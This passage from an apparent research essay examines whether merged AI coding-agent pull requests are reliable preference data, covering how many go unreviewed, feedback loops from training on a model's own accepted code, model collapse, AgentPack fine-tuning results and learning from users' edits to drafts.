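If people merge agents' code without reading it, the merge adds little evidence about their preferences. Duma and colleagues report that 61.4 percent of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated part received no review from either people or machines. By the same count, 84 percent received no review from a person. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite the 61.4 percent figure as the share without human review.

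These figures probably overstate the lack of review. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 reviews, which is also the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, so they seem to have left out formal approvals and comments on single lines. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 24.2 percent of the same pull requests had at least one formal review.

How often people comment on a pull request also depends on the repository. In projects where both agents and people submit pull requests, the counts by Duma and colleagues imply that people commented on about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the human ones. But 26 percent of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6 percent of those on human work.

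None of these figures is limited to merged code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests in projects that use agents. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, close to the rate of about 14 percent for humans' pull requests.

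The person who launched the agent is often the only reviewer. Averaged across projects and the whole period, this was true of 40.1 percent of merged agent pull requests, while somebody else took part in 25.4 percent. The author was the only person in the discussion in 21.5 percent of human pull requests, and somebody else took part in 48 percent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the launcher counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but not if it is considered a tool. The launcher's approval can be used in preference data as a human judgement of machine-written code, but it does not show that another maintainer would have agreed. It may also be hasty, like the quick self-merges that Qi and colleagues found.

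The amount of review depends on the type of change. In projects that merge some work unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no human review for 69 percent of agents' test changes and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Trainers who use accepted tests as a reward could therefore end up scoring other models against an agent's misunderstanding of a request.

### Training a model on its own accepted output

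When a maintainer merges an agent's code, a later version of the agent's model may train on it as an example of what people want. Whether this helps depends on how carefully people select the code.

Suppose a model raises an exception for an empty list in 40 percent of its attempts and returns zero in the rest. Maintainers who read the code accept 90 percent of the exceptions and 60 percent of the zeros. Exceptions then make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or half, of the accepted code. If the next model reproduces that mixture, it will raise an exception 50 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for projects that merge some or all code unread:

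| Code that maintainers read | Exceptions after one round | Exceptions after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 69% |
| Half | 44% | 53% |
| None | 40% | 40% |

Each round of training moves the model towards what maintainers prefer if they read its commits carefully, but otherwise the model only learns to repeat itself. Training can also reinforce a mistake. If hurried maintainers are more likely to accept code that returns zero than code that raises an exception, because the crash goes away, the model will raise exceptions less often each round.

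Rare solutions can disappear from training data by chance. If a model uses a good but unusual approach once in 1,000 attempts on average, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on that sample may stop producing the approach, and maintainers then can't select it. Researchers call this kind of loss over repeated rounds of training model collapse. Keeping human-written examples in the training data protects against it, because the model can still learn the unusual approach from them.

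Accepted agent code can also make good training data, at least for a different model. AgentPack contains 1.8 million edits by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent, collected by Zi and colleagues, who then fine-tuned small models on part of it. The table shows how often the models fixed a bug in a Python function. EditCoder is an earlier approach that trained on human commits.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | EditCoder's data | AgentPack |
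|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 19% | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 33% | 34% |

Three of the four models learned more from the agents' edits. The agents' longer descriptions (a median of 383 characters, against 57 in the older data) may have helped, but Zi and colleagues did not test this separately. Stronger models wrote the edits and weaker ones learned from them in a single round, so the experiment can't show what happens in the loop, where a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

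### Using only older history

A trainer can avoid the loop by using only commits that predate AI tools, as the Themis team did with its commits from before March 2019. A cutoff at the end of 2024 would exclude most agents' work, but not code that programmers wrote with AI suggestions. In a 2023 GitHub survey that Khosravani and Mockus cite, 92 percent of developers said they used AI coding tools. Excluding that code too would require a cutoff several years earlier.

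A model trained only on old commits becomes more outdated every year. It learns nothing about newer languages and may call functions that libraries have since removed. It also misses changes in how projects work. Khosravani and Mockus found no `CLAUDE.md` files in their December 2024 data, but by April 2026 configuration files for Claude appeared in 21,078 projects. According to research that Farrag cites, instruction files for agents most often describe a project's conventions and architecture. Older history has none of these files, which are among the clearest statements of what maintainers want from an agent.

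A better compromise is to apply the cutoff only where authorship matters most. A trainer could take examples of human-written code from older commits and preferences from recent reviews and edits that a person demonstrably made.

### Learning from edits to a draft

When a person edits an agent's code before merging it, the draft and the edited version make a better preference pair than an ordinary commit does. Suppose a contributor asks an agent to fix issue 41, the agent writes code that returns zero for an empty list, and the contributor changes it to raise an exception. Both versions answer the same request, and the contributor was looking at the draft when changing it. The edit is unlikely to reflect a later change in circumstances, because no project had accepted the draft. The pair also shows a mistake that a model actually made.

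Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE for learning from such edits. It leaves the language model unchanged and stores a user's preferences as written descriptions, which the user can read and correct. Their algorithm, CIPHER, handles each request as follows:

1. It finds the most similar earlier requests and the preferences it inferred from them.
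2. The language model combines these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version.
4. If the cost is low, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise, the language model writes a new description that best explains the edit, and CIPHER stores that.

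After the edit to `average`, CIPHER might store "raise an exception for empty input" and use it when the contributor next asks for a function that computes a median. Li and Xu's method for learning from old commits also records lessons, but it learned them from drafts that no maintainer had seen.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 requests for each task. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages summarised in bullet points, but the agent wasn't told which documents came from Wikipedia. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods tested.

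The simulated user was more consistent than a person would be, because it checked every draft and edited only those that failed to meet the hidden preference. A real programmer may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they haven't read it. CIPHER treats both cases as confirmation, so unread drafts could reinforce a wrong guess about what the programmer wants.

### How much people revise agents' pull requests

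*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares pull requests written with Claude Code to human ones. About 55 percent of the Claude Code pull requests and 59 percent of the human ones needed no revision, and the amount of revision did not differ significantly. Of the revisions to Claude Code's work, 47.7 percent fixed bugs and 29 percent dealt with documentation. A frequent fault was optimistic error handling that did not separate recoverable errors from unrecoverable ones. The reviewer's objection to `return 0` was similar, so these revisions may contain useful evidence about error handling.

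There are enough human edits to agents' code to be useful. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found 4,339 agent pull requests to which a developer had added commits. It counted any commit without a known agent's mark as the developer's, so some of these edits may be machine-written.

People seem to change documentation written by agents very little. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that people deleted nothing from 41 of 119 files after the agent's additions. In the 102 files where agents had added at least as many lines as people deleted, an average of 86.8 percent of the added lines remained. This could mean that the documentation was good or that few people read it closely.

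Agents also make many of the revisions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied agents' pull requests that fixed earlier merges and found that agents wrote, on average, 87.4 percent of the commits added between opening and merging. A trainer who treated every revision as a human correction would mostly be comparing two versions by the same machine. In these cases, the person may have contributed a comment telling the agent what to change. If that comment is on GitHub, the trainer can keep it with the two versions, as with an ordinary review comment.

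People may do more of the work over a file's lifetime. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study of 508 agent-generated files in which people wrote 83.2 percent of all commits. People probably made many of those commits to meet new requests, so the commits don't show that the original code was wrong.

### Private logs of coding tools

The most useful edits are often missing from the public record. If a contributor changes a model's `return 0` to an exception before committing, Git stores only the exception. Zi and colleagues note that AgentPack lacks the original prompts and the agents' intermediate steps, and that failed attempts probably never reached GitHub.

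A company that makes a coding tool can record each suggestion, whether the programmer accepted it and how they edited it. Such logs could supply the rejected drafts that public history lacks. But outside researchers usually can't inspect these logs for the kinds of errors they have found in public data.

Accepting a suggestion is also a different decision from merging a pull request. A programmer can accept a line in a second, before running any tests, and delete it a minute later. The *AIDev* paper describes research by Ziegler and others, who found that the share of suggestions developers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than coarse measures of output were. The share varied markedly between users and over time, so acceptance depends partly on the user, just as merging depends partly on the repository. A tool's maker could learn more by checking the project's Git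 history to see whether accepted suggestions survived review and later bug fixes.
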